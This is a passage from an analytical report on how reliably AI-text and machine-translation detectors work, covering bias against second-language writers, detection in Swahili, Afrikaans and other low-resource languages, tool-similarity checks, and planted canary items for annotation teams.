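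Twelve of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays higher average scores, but the difference was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for all but three detectors. Those three were also poor at telling human essays from machine-written ones. On a separate set of essays, their AUROCs were 0.26, 0.48 and 0.67, so two of them did worse than guessing. Desklib, the most accurate detector in the study with an AUROC of 0.99, scored the two groups almost identically.

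Stowe and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of learner status after accounting for text length, perplexity and other characteristics of the writers. Four detectors showed an effect against learners that was statistically significant and large enough to matter. This method may understate the problem, because if learners are flagged for their writing's low perplexity, adjusting for perplexity removes part of the effect. The unadjusted differences avoid this problem, and they were also mostly small.

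Across the 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to be less biased (correlation −0.49). Bias here means how well the regression predicted each detector's errors from all the variables together, including length and perplexity, so it doesn't isolate how the detectors treat language learners.

The averages also hide differences among learners. Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, since non-White learners wrote 9,443 of the essays and White learners wrote 1,221, and a smaller group needs a bigger difference to reach significance. Still, a detector with a low average gap may not treat speakers of every first language alike.

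In *Is AI Text Detection Biased?*, Stowe (2026) stresses that the results depend on the detector and advises organisations to test each one on their own data. The researchers work for Pindrop, which sells detection technology, but others can check the findings because the data and detectors are publicly available.

### Commercial detectors on English

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of them, Originality.AI 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%, while RoBERTa flagged 95%. Pangram also missed less than 3% of the machine passages.

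The detector flagged none of the 1,992 passages, which supports a false-positive rate below about 0.15% for similar text. However, Jabarian and Imas did not separate native from non-native writers. If second-language writers had produced only 1% of the passages, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate for those writers would still have had about a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of their passages.

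Isley and colleagues had the information that the Chicago study lacked. They found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged admissions essays from before ChatGPT more often when the applicants were international or had taken an English test. The test was realistic, with essays of 250 to 500 words, but applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many annotators.

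The next table brings together the results for commercial detectors on English text that people wrote.

| Detector | Human texts | Were the writers learners? | Flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1,992 passages in six genres | Not recorded | 0% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Pangram | 5,000 scientific abstracts | Not recorded | 0.02% | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| GPTZero | 1,992 passages in six genres | Not recorded | 0.7% | Jabarian and Imas |
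| Plagramme | 91 TOEFL essays | Yes | 23.1% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| Plagramme | 88 American school essays | Presumably not | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |

Plagramme's results show that the gap in the 2023 data has shrunk but not disappeared. Plagramme flagged 2% of Czech learners' essays but 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%). Its scores on the English essays barely correlated with surprisal, so low perplexity does not seem to be the reason. Memorised exam phrases may be a cause, but nobody has tested this.

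Keeping false positives very low can also mean missing machine text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram, which had wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. An annotation team may accept this trade-off to avoid wrongly excluding someone from a small pool, but it shouldn't treat an unflagged text as proven human work.

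### What vendors say

Companies that sell detectors dispute the charge of bias. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin responded to the 2023 study by saying its false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Even if this is accurate, it does little to protect annotators, whose justifications of a sentence or two are far shorter than that.

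Copyleaks' *AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content* reports that the company's detector wrongly flagged 12 of 7,482 texts by learners of English, or 0.16%. The rate ranged from zero in essays by school students to 0.55% in one collection of learner texts. Copyleaks ran the test itself in August 2024 and describes the result as 99.84% accuracy. Because humans wrote every text, a detector that never flags anything would have scored 100%. The company does not report what share of AI-written text the detector catches at the same threshold, or whether any of the test texts were in the detector's training data.

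Independent work supports the more modest claim that bias is avoidable. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that the 2023 study used a small dataset. It also cites later research by Jiang and colleagues, in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. But a team that buys a general-purpose product usually can't tell how carefully its developer handled second-language writing.

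### Polishing with a chatbot

Second-language writers have good reason to ask a chatbot to correct their English, but doing so may now get them flagged more often than their own style does. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests of Pangram and GPTZero on academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after a language model had lightly refined them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A team that allows grammar help would therefore wrongly accuse people who had followed its rules, as with the polished texts in Ozaman's Kazakh test.

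A detector can also look biased when second-language writers use chatbots more than others do. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The researchers attribute the difference to greater AI use, since the earlier essays showed no such gap in false positives. A team that finds more flags among its second-language writers cannot tell from the flags alone whether the detector is biased or those writers use chatbots more. To find out, the team would need to test the detector on writing from both groups that it knows was produced without AI.

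### What English results cannot show about other languages

Desklib is the clearest example of why English results shouldn't be applied to other languages. Its results for English learners and other American students were almost identical, yet it flagged more than half of the human-written passages in Ozaman's Kazakh test. A fairness test that compares learners with native speakers might miss this failure, because a detector can flag both groups equally often and still be too inaccurate to be useful.

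English results also can't predict whether learners' writing in another language will look more or less like machine text. The effect reversed between English and Czech, and these are only two languages. In agglutinative languages such as Kazakh, learners might make even more of the mistakes in word endings that raise surprisal. But a scoring model that handles the language very poorly may assign correct words as much surprisal as misspelt ones, which would weaken the effect. The learners' first languages matter as well. The essays in *Who Writes What* come mostly from Asian learners of English and may be a poor guide to the English of Zulu or Hausa speakers.

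Some annotators fit neither category neatly, such as those who speak a language at home but learned to write mainly in English, French or Russian at school. They might use unconventional spelling, which a predictability-based detector would tend to classify as human. They might also translate familiar phrases from the language they were schooled in, and the effect of this on a trained classifier is unknown. None of the studies above tested this group, although a team recruiting for a low-resource language is likely to encounter it.

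A team could find out how large the risk of false accusations is for English justifications by collecting samples written under supervision. The team could also let annotators write their justifications in the language they write best. That would remove the disadvantage of writing in a second language, but the team would need reviewers who can read the justifications and probably could not rely on a detector.

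## Telling machine translation from human translation

A detector for AI-written text can use differences in content, such as a chatbot's lack of specific detail. Human and machine translations of the same text lack these differences because the source fixes the content. If a team pays annotators to translate 500 English questions into Swahili and one of them pastes every question into a translation tool, the pasted translations will contain the same facts as the honest ones, in nearly the same order, and differ only in wording.

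Detectors that do well on AI-written text can do little better than guessing when distinguishing machine translation from human translation. García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2026), in *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, tested LLMixtic, which had come first among 125 entries in a 2024 contest for detecting machine-written text. They trained it on human and machine translations of news, and it classified between 49% and 57% correctly, where guessing gives 50%. They had reproduced its contest result with the same code, so faulty software is an unlikely explanation. The training set may have been too small for it, but an ordinary encoder fine-tuned on the same data reached 55% to 68%.

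### What human translations share with machine ones

Translated text tends to differ from text written directly in the same language. Linguists call these differences translationese, a term that *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) traces to Martin Gellerstam's work in 1986. According to *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019), translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit than original texts, and they keep some features of the source language.

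People sometimes add translationese that a machine translation didn't have. *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, 2021) gives an example from a Czech news story. Standard Czech expresses "more receptive" in one word, which the translation tool used correctly, but the person correcting its output replaced that word with a two-word form that copies the English.

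Human translators leave weaker traces than machines do, but software can still detect them. In *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) tried to identify which text in a translated pair was the original. They assumed that a translation is easier to predict from its original than the other way round. In widely used languages, their method identified the original for 82% to 96% of machine-translated documents and 60% to 81% of human-translated ones.

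A stiff, literal Swahili sentence is evidence of translation, but only weak evidence of machine translation. Toral notes that non-professionals tend to translate more literally than professionals do. Annotators with no training in translation may therefore have their work wrongly flagged as machine translation more often, though how much more often is unknown.

Translationese is more informative when the task was to write an original answer, because even signs of human translation would be unexpected there. But it doesn't prove that the writer outsourced the work, since people who went to school in English may use English phrasing when they write in another language.

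### Classifiers with and without the source text

The simplest method is to fine-tune an encoder on translations labelled human or machine, without showing it the source text. *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation* (van der Werff, van Noord and Toral, 2022) applies this method to single news sentences translated from German into English. The best encoder was right 66% of the time on output from the translation tool DeepL, compared with 55% for a simpler program that used only words and word pairs.

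A second method gives the encoder both the source sentence and the translation, so it can learn how closely a translation follows the original. *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios* (Chichirau, van Noord and Toral, 2023) reports that this raised mDeBERTa's accuracy from 70% to 75% on Google's translations and from 65% to 72% on DeepL's. Annotation teams can always use this method for translation tasks because they supply the source text.

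García-Romero and colleagues replaced the encoder with a translation model, NLLB. Their program gives NLLB the source and the submitted translation, then passes the model's internal representation of each word to a small classifier. For German–Spanish translations by one system, accuracy was 80%, compared with 66% for an encoder that also had the source. The training data came from only 793 source sentences, which is encouraging for languages with few examples. But training was sometimes unstable. With another system's output for the same language pair, accuracy varied from 51% to 72% across three runs.

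NLLB covers about 200 languages, many of them low-resource, so the approach could in principle extend to them. The researchers tested it only on news translated into English, German, Russian and Spanish. Chichirau and colleagues included Kazakh and Gujarati, but as source languages. Their classifier, trained on translations from German, was right 69% of the time on Google's translations from Kazakh and 62% on those from Gujarati. The classifier judged only English text, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on translations into Kazakh.

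### Translating the submission back and forth

The third method translates a text into another language and back, then measures how much it changed. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, noticed that text changes a lot on the first round trip and less on each one after that. Machine-translated text has already been through a translation tool once, so a round trip should change it less than it changes human text.

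To check an English sentence, their detector uses Google to translate it into French and back. It then compares the result with the submitted sentence using BLEU, which scores shared words and phrases from 0 to 1. In their example, the round trip changed "suitable" to "appropriate", "happy" to "pleased" and "viewpoint" to "point of view" in the human version, among other changes, and the BLEU score was 0.41. In the machine version of the same sentence, the only change was from "When" to "Once", and the score was 0.96.

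A classifier trained on these scores was right 75% of the time, against 63% for the best earlier method. It worked best when the round trip went through the language the text had been translated from, but a round trip through Spanish also beat the earlier methods on text translated from French. However, van der Werff and colleagues point out that this kind of test compares machine translations with original writing. Human translations may be harder than original writing to tell apart from machine translations.

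The method also depends on how good the translation tool is. If the tool translates Zulu badly in both directions, it may garble human-written and machine-translated sentences alike, and the difference between their scores would shrink. Nguyen-Son and colleagues suggest that their method suits low-resource languages, but they tested it only on English text.

### Tests in Swahili and Afrikaans

*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on low-resource languages. The study tested detectors on translations into English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, without giving the detectors the source text. The English and Spanish material included European Union legislation and medical text, and the English material also included conversational sentences. The Swahili and Afrikaans material came from conversational sentences and FLORES+,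 a general translation benchmark.

Four fairly small open models produced the machine translations. Three were general language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the fourth was a version of NLLB. The researchers fine-tuned mDeBERTa and XLM-R on 110,000 examples each for English and Spanish, all from legislation. For Swahili and Afrikaans, they had only 3,000 examples each, all from FLORES+.

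Researchers also asked general language models whether a person or a machine had translated a text. In Swahili and Afrikaans, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 recognised 73% to 83% of human translations but only 14% to 46% of machine ones. The high rate for human translations mostly reflects the models' tendency to answer "human". On Swahili FLORES+, GPT-5 labelled 25% of human translations as machine-made but only 14% of machine ones, so a flag from it was weak evidence that a person had translated the text. The most useful flags came from Claude on conversational Swahili, where it flagged 37% of machine translations and 17% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2.

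Adding six labelled examples to the prompt did not fix this. On conversational Swahili, Claude caught 41% of machine translations, up from 37%, but it also flagged 35% of human ones, up from 17%, which cut the likelihood ratio to 1.2.

The fine-tuned encoders caught far more machine translations, but on single sentences they also flagged many human ones. The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of human translations and the share of machine translations classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. On single sentences in the two languages, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. The table shows the two kinds of error separately. "Chunks" are consecutive sentences joined into passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences.

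| Test | Encoder | Sentences: human flagged | Sentences: machine caught | Chunks: human flagged | Chunks: machine caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans FLORES+ | mDeBERTa | 38% | 72% | 4% | 98% |
| Afrikaans FLORES+ | XLM-R | 39% | 67% | 15% | 89% |
| Afrikaans conversation | mDeBERTa | 37% | 71% | 7% | 95% |
| Afrikaans conversation | XLM-R | 28% | 78% | 22% | 82% |
| Swahili FLORES+ | mDeBERTa | 38% | 70% | 29% | 75% |
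| Swahili FLORES+ | XLM-R | 40% | 68% | 27% | 77% |
| Swahili conversation | mDeBERTa | 44% | 62% | 40% | 64% |
| Swahili conversation | XLM-R | 48% | 58% | 19% | 87% |

On single sentences, the encoders wrongly flagged between 28% and 48% of the human translations as machine translations, so an honest annotator who submitted 100 sentences could expect dozens of flags.

With longer passages, mDeBERTa's balanced accuracy on FLORES+ rose from 0.67 to 0.97 in Afrikaans but reached only 0.73 in Swahili. XLM-R did better than mDeBERTa on conversational Swahili and worse in Afrikaans, so a team could not have known in advance which encoder to choose. The study does not explain the gap between the languages, but Afrikaans may be easier for the encoders because it is similar to Dutch, which they probably handle well.

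Even the best result would not justify excluding anyone. mDeBERTa is about 26 times as likely to flag an Afrikaans FLORES+ chunk if it is a machine translation than if it is a human one. If 5% of submissions are machine translations, 58% of such flags would be correct. The 4% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because the FLORES+ test set had only 500 sentences per language. Joining the sentences into chunks leaves at most about 250, so the rate depends on a handful of flagged human passages.

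The detectors wrongly flagged more human translations when the subject matter changed. The English encoders were trained on legislation, where mDeBERTa flagged 40% of human-translated sentences as machine output. On medical text it flagged 63%, while the share of machine-translated sentences it caught barely changed, from 72% to 69%. A detector trained on official documents may therefore be unfair to people who translate everyday questions.

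### Translation systems missing from the training data

An annotator may use a translation tool whose output was not in the detector's training data. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested this by translating the English and Spanish material with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which they had used to produce training examples. The encoders' detection rates were 6 to 12 percentage points lower on this text than on text from the four systems used in training. On chunks of English legislation, for example, mDeBERTa's detection rate fell from 94% to 85%. Detection improved overall on longer passages, but the gap barely narrowed.

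The researchers did not repeat this test in Swahili or Afrikaans. All the figures in the table are for familiar systems, but an annotator is more likely to use a popular chatbot or Google Translate than a small open model. The three commercial models are also more than a year old, and their successors may translate these languages better.

Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for the drop, because the commercial models probably also translate better than the four small ones. García-Romero and colleagues' results suggest that some systems are harder to detect than others, whether or not the detector was trained on them. Their detector sometimes recognised output from M2M, a 2021 translation model it had never been trained on, more accurately than output from the system it had been trained on. By contrast, Tower, a language model adapted for translation, was the hardest of three systems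 to detect in five of six language pairs, even when the detector had been trained on Tower's output.

In García-Romero and colleagues' experiments, training on several languages at once usually improved results, but training on several translation systems at once did not generally help. A team working on a few related languages might therefore gain by pooling its examples.

### Does bad translation give itself away?

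Translation tools make more mistakes in many low-resource languages, which could make their output easier to detect. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested this by scoring each machine translation with COMET, a program that estimates quality by comparing a translation with the source and a human translation. The next table shows the share of machine translations detected at each quality level, with all four languages combined.

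| Detector | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, with examples | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| XLM-R, sentences | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| mDeBERTa, chunks | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| XLM-R, chunks | 82% | 80% | 83% |

Claude and the chunk-based mDeBERTa both missed far more of the good translations than of the poor ones, and GPT-5 and Gemini showed almost the same pattern as Claude. Any advantage these detectors get from a low-resource language's poor translation tools will shrink as the tools improve. The other three encoders caught high-quality and low-quality translations about equally well, so they must rely on something other than obvious mistakes.

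Poor translation tools did not make machine translations easy to detect in every low-resource language. Without examples, the prompted models detected 37% to 46% of machine translations in conversational Swahili, which was more than the 14% to 30% they detected in conversational English but less than the 56% to 60% in Spanish. The lack of data that weakens a translation tool can also weaken a detector, which needs a good model of the language to identify translation errors.

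Older studies found that a classifier trained on good translations can miss bad ones. Chichirau and colleagues trained a classifier on DeepL's output and tested it on English translations from Finnish by one of the lowest-ranked systems in a 2019 contest. It was right only 31% of the time, much worse than guessing. Van der Werff and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy and suggest that bad translations have different features, such as odd word order, which a classifier cannot learn from good ones. Including bad translations in the training data would probably help, so a team should collect output from the weak free tools that annotators might use as well as from the best chatbots.

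Developers can also train translation models to produce less translationese. In *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024) used classifiers much like the ones above to train an English–Dutch model on novels and other books. They rewarded the model when a classifier rated its output as natural and COMET rated it as accurate. Its translations used a richer vocabulary and were no less accurate. If developers of popular translation tools did the same, detectors that look for translationese would catch fewer machine translations.

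### When a person corrects the machine's draft

Post-editing makes machine translation harder to tell from human translation. Toral compared human, post-edited and machine translations by type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Across six comparisons, the ratio was 1% to 5% lower for post-edited text than for human translations, and 3% to 11% lower for raw machine output. Post-editors restored some of the variety that the machine lost, but the machine draft still influenced them.

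These are averages over hundreds of sentences, so they don't show that anyone can recognise a single post-edited text. Toral describes an earlier experiment by Daems and colleagues on news translated from English into Dutch. Neither translation students nor a classifier using 55 linguistic features could tell which translations were post-edited.

The amount of a machine translation that survives human editing depends heavily on the language. In the Aya project, annotators edited about 85% of the machine-translated test prompts in both French and Russian, but Singh and colleagues report that the edits affected about 37% of the words in Russian and under 6% in French. *DivEMT* (2022) found similar variation among six languages, with Ukrainian needing the most editing and Dutch and Italian the least. A classifier would probably label the French prompts as machine translations and might take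 many of the Russian ones for human work, although people had checked both.

An annotator who makes few edits is not necessarily careless. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), reviewers changed only 37 of 150 machine-translated German–English segments because they judged the rest good enough. They left even more of the human translations unchanged. Small edits can also greatly improve a translation. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports that automatic scores barely improved after post-editing, while human judges saw significant improvements. If a team allows post-editing, a machine-translation flag is almost no evidence of whether the annotator did the job properly.

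A team that forbids post-editing may still have trouble noticing it. In 2020, the organisers of WMT, an annual translation contest, commissioned a Czech translation of 130 news documents from an agency. They banned machine translation and warned that they could detect post-editing. The agency post-edited anyway, and the organisers didn't notice. Checking quality would not have helped, because human judges rated the result above every machine translation in the contest.

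Kloudová and colleagues became suspicious because the agency's translation was unusually close to the output of one online tool. They then found mistakes by the tool that the post-editor had not corrected. The tool had changed the company name "Endeavor" to "Endeavour" and translated police "officers" with a word for military officers. When they investigated, the agency acknowledged what had happened.

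Undetected post-editing can also contaminate the data used to build detectors. Yemanberhan and colleagues say they cannot rule it out in their own human translations. Some of the "false" flags in their study may therefore be correct, and some of the text labeled human in the encoders' training data may be lightly edited machine output.

### Short items

Many annotation tasks involve translating very short texts, such as a menu option, a category name or a one-line question. There may be only one natural translation, which a competent annotator and a translation tool will both produce. Van der Werff and colleagues found that 3.9% of DeepL's translations in their news test set were identical to the human ones. No detector can separate identical texts. If a share s of the machine translations match the human ones exactly, and the two kinds are equally common, the highest possible accuracy is

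1 − s/2.

For the news sentences, a detector's accuracy can't exceed 98%, a limit that hardly matters. If half of a team's short items have only one natural translation, the limit is 75%, because any detector that flags pasted machine translations of those items will also flag the identical translations that people wrote themselves.

Checking many items from the same annotator gives a team more evidence, but counting flags is a poor way to combine it. Chichirau and colleagues' classifier was right on about 72% of single sentences. If its errors were independent and equally common for both kinds of translation, a majority vote over a 13-sentence document, roughly the average length, would be right about 96% of the time. In practice, the vote was right 73% of the time. The errors probably clustered within documents or fell mainly on one kind of translation, and voting doesn't correct either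 pattern.

Fine-tuning the classifier on whole documents raised its accuracy to 86%. A team could try joining each annotator's translations into longer passages before running the detector. But the documents were continuous news stories, and a list of unrelated menu options may not contain the same clues. Joining items could also hide an annotator who used machine translation only for the difficult ones.

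## Comparing a submission with what translation tools produce

A team that gives annotators sentences to translate can run the same sentences through Google Translate or a chatbot and see whether a submission is suspiciously close to the output. This engine-match check doesn't require training examples or a scoring model that predicts the language well. But it does require output from the tool the annotator used, so the team has to guess which tool that was.

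### The FLORES-101 rule

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes such a check in detail. FLORES-101 is the forerunner of FLORES+, the benchmark used in the Swahili and Afrikaans tests above. Professional agencies translated its 3,001 English sentences into about a hundred languages. The instructions forbade translation tools, but the most serious problem the automatic checks found was text copied from those tools.

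The check measures similarity with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 100. It splits every language with the same tokeniser, because some languages, such as Burmese and Khmer, don't separate words with spaces. It then calculates what share of the submission's tokens, pairs of tokens, triples and runs of four also occur in the tool's output. If these shares are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the score is

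100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

with a deduction if the submission is shorter than the tool's output.

Let x be the submitted sentence, and y_A and y_B the translations by tools A and B. The rule treats x as a copy of tool A's output if

spBLEU(x, y_A) > 50 and spBLEU(x, y_A) − spBLEU(x, y_B) > 20.

If only tool A supports the language, a score above 50 is enough.

A single match had no consequences, but if more than 10% of the sentences in a set broke the rule, the agency had to translate the set again before human judges assessed it. Counting all reasons for rejection, including poor quality, 45 languages needed re-translation, at least one of them three times.

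Goyal and colleagues chose the cut-offs by clustering scores from tens of languages. Clustering shows where the scores fall into groups, but not how often an honest translator's work would score above the cut-offs. In one language with signs of copying, many sentences scored between 80 and 100, so the worst cases were well above the cut-offs.

### One sentence under the rule

This invented example is in English so that the overlap is easy to see, and each word counts as one token. Tool A's translation is "The market near the old bridge opens at midday on Fridays". Tool B's translation is "The market by the old bridge opens on Fridays at noon".

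| Submission | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market near the old bridge opens at noon on Fridays | 74 | 35 | Copy of A |
| The market beside the old bridge opens at noon on Fridays | 45 | 35 | Accepted |
| The market by the old bridge opens at noon on Fridays | 45 | 69 | Copy of B |

The first submission is what an annotator would get by pasting tool A's output and changing "midday" to "noon". It shares 10 of its 11 words with that output, 8 of 10 word pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 5 of 8 four-word sequences, which gives a score of 74. Also changing "near" to "beside" lowers the score to 45, and the rule accepts the sentence.

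An annotator who had never used either tool could easily write the third version, but the rule would treat it as a copy of tool B. The three submissions differ only in a preposition, so a team should look at the share of matches across many sentences, as Goyal and colleagues did.

### Should a translation resemble every tool equally?

Gala, Chitale and colleagues (2023), in *IndicTrans2*, used a different test for a benchmark of 2,527 English sentences translated into 22 Indian languages. They switched off machine translation in their annotation software, then calculated BLEU scores between each annotator's batch and the output of Google, Microsoft Azure, NLLB and an earlier IndicTrans model. If the scores for any two tools differed by more than 10 points, they suspected the annotator had used the higher-scoring tool. They then gave the batch to a new annotator and repeated the check.

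This test has no minimum similarity score for rejecting a batch. It would reject a batch that scored 45 against one tool and 30 against another. Such a batch could be an edited copy that the FLORES-101 rule would miss. But the test would accept a batch that was almost identical to every tool's output.

The test also assumes that unaided translations resemble the output of every tool about equally. This may be wrong if one tool is much better than the rest, because good translations tend to resemble each other. *XOR QA* shows how large the differences between tools can be. It compares professional English translations of questions in six languages with the output of Google and of Helsinki, a family of open translation models.

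| Source language | BLEU with Google | BLEU with Helsinki | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 86.9 | 33.0 | 53.9 |
| Japanese | 38.2 | 19.8 | 18.4 |
| Arabic | 53.9 | 35.9 | 18.0 |
| Russian | 52.9 | 37.3 | 15.6 |
| Korean | 44.7 | 31.8 | 12.9 |
| Finnish | 30.2 | 29.8 | 0.4 |

A 10-point limit would reject five of the six sets. *XOR QA* suggests that Google's lead comes from how its system was trained, which is plausible for gaps of 13 to 18 points. But Bengali's score of 86.9 could mean that some translators still copied Google after the screening round, although the paper doesn't draw that conclusion. To separate copying from tool quality, a team would need to know how closely supervised translators match each tool on similar sentences.

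### One tool, short texts and edited copies

The second tool in the FLORES-101 rule protects honest translators. If a sentence has only one natural translation, an honest submission scores 100 against each tool, the difference between the scores is zero, and the rule accepts it. If only one tool covers the language, there is no second score to offset the 100, and the rule counts the sentence as a copy. Short and formulaic sentences are the most prone to this error. Even with two tools, the rule can miss real copying of these sentences, because when the outputs are identical, it is impossible to tell which one an annotator pasted, or whether the annotator pasted anything.

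A two-word menu option may not contain a run of four tokens, so the formula needs an adjustment. Counting exact matches over many items is simpler. Pavlick, Post and colleagues (2014), in *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk*, did this with single words. They paid 5,281 crowd workers to translate words from 100 languages into English and showed the words as images to prevent copying and pasting. For the 51 languages that Google Translate covered at the time, they measured how often each worker's answers were identical to Google's.

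Pavlick and colleagues expected honest workers to match Google fairly often, since its translations were usually right. They removed only the 500 workers with the highest overlap, all above 70%, and kept about 90% of the translations. Some of the translations they kept were probably still the result of cheating. Workers living where few people speak Irish, mostly in India, translated it about as well as workers in countries where it is spoken, which the researchers considered implausible.

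Editing weakens the check but does not always defeat it. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) compared several ways of translating English into German and found that versions based on the same first draft stayed very similar after post-editing. The post-edited Czech news translation described earlier was also identifiable by its similarity to one tool's output. A lower similarity cut-off would catch more edited copies but also flag more people whose wording happens to be similar.

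Chatbots make the comparison harder still. A chatbot can word a translation differently each time, and an annotator can ask it for a freer version, so the team may never reproduce the text the annotator received. Conventional tools change too. *XOR QA* notes that Google constantly updates its system, so a team should save the tools' output when it hands out the work instead of generating it months later.

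### What the FLORES checks let through

In 2024, native speakers reviewed the published FLORES translations in four African languages. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) reports how many sentences in each of the benchmark's two public parts needed at least one correction.

| Language | First part (997 sentences) | Second part (1,012 sentences) |
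|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Zulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Xitsonga | not given | 8.2% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |

Most of these errors are not evidence of machine translation. The reviewers corrected spelling, inconsistent terms and missing words, and they suspected automatic translation only in Hausa, where many sentences were incoherent. When they compared the Hausa data with new output from Google Translate, they found few exact matches but several of the same wrong word choices. Google Translate may have changed since the agencies did the work, and the reviewers didn't test other tools. Some of the new Google translations were better than the benchmark's.

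If the suspicion is right, the Hausa text could have passed the engine-match check in several ways. The translators may have edited the output, or used a tool that Goyal and colleagues didn't compare. The 10% allowance would also have let through up to 300 of the 3,001 sentences, even if they were exact copies.

Human judges didn't catch the problem either. Every language in FLORES-101 scored at least 90 out of 100 for quality, but *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) points out that Goyal and colleagues never explained the score in detail. *SMOL* (2025), a newer set of professional translations into 115 languages, acknowledges that it still needs review by community members who did not produce it.

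One Zulu error shows how hard it is to tell from a mistake whether a translator used a tool. The translation turned Whitehall, the London street, into "Odongeni Olumhlophe", roughly "at the white wall". Abdulmumin and colleagues don't attribute this to a tool, and a person who had never heard of the street might have done the same. The mistake would be much stronger evidence of tool use if the team knew beforehand that a popular tool made it and that competent Zulu translators did not.

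### Planting an item that tools get wrong

A canary item is a planted sentence that a translation tool or chatbot handles in a recognisably different way from a competent speaker. The sentence might contain a word with two meanings, an idiom that makes no sense word for word, or a local name made of ordinary words. It might also target an error the team has already seen a tool make.

A canary has to be an item that the tool and a good translator translate differently. Ordinary test questions can't detect the use of a translation tool. Pavlick and colleagues planted two words with known translations in each batch of ten. These exposed workers who typed nonsense, but not workers who used Google Translate, because Google usually gave the right answer.

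Suppose the source sentence is "The nurses from Mercy Hill arrived on Monday". Mercy Hill is an invented neighbourhood whose residents use its English name even when they speak the local language. A tool that doesn't recognise the name may translate "mercy" and "hill" separately. The sentence looks like any other item, and an honest annotator has no reason to get it wrong.

Native speakers have to find such sentences, because someone who doesn't speak the language can't tell which renderings sound wrong. They should write down in advance which renderings count as a hit. Otherwise, a reviewer who already suspects the writer may treat any clumsy phrase as proof.

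The team should then run the item through every tool that annotators are likely to use, running chatbots several times, and count how often the telltale rendering appears. It should also ask speakers outside the annotation pool to translate the item under supervision without tools, and count how often the same rendering appears. These speakers should come from different regions. If the annotators are ordinary bilingual speakers, some of these speakers should be too, because professional translators might avoid a literal translation that an honest amateur would write.

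The second measurement is difficult in a small language. If 20 supervised speakers all avoid the tool's rendering, up to 14% of similar speakers could still produce it, by the same formula as for detectors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the team would need to test 59 speakers, none of whom produce it. Few teams with only ten annotators will find 59 more people to test.

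### From a hit to a probability

Suppose the Mercy Hill item works well. People who outsource the sentence submit the tool's rendering 95% of the time, and honest translators produce it 5% of the time. A hit then has a likelihood ratio of 95/5 = 19. If the team starts with a 5% suspicion that an annotator outsources, the odds are 1 to 19. After one hit, they become

(1/19) × 19 = 1,

which is a probability of 50%. Among 1,000 such annotators, 50 would outsource and 950 would be honest, and each group would produce about 47 hits.

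If the annotator also fails a second, independent canary of the same quality, the odds that they used a tool rise to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Avoiding a canary is equally strong evidence against tool use, so failing one and avoiding one leaves the probability at 5%. The team must therefore count all the canaries it planted. An honest annotator who translates 20 of them has about a 26% chance of failing at least two. Failing only two of 20 is evidence of honesty, unless the annotator uses a tool for only some of the work.

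These results depend on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that the 95% hit rate applies to everyone who outsources. If only 40% of them use the tool that makes this mistake, and the rest make it as rarely as honest translators do, the hit rate among outsourcers falls to 41%. One hit then raises the probability of outsourcing from 5% to 30%, instead of to 50%.

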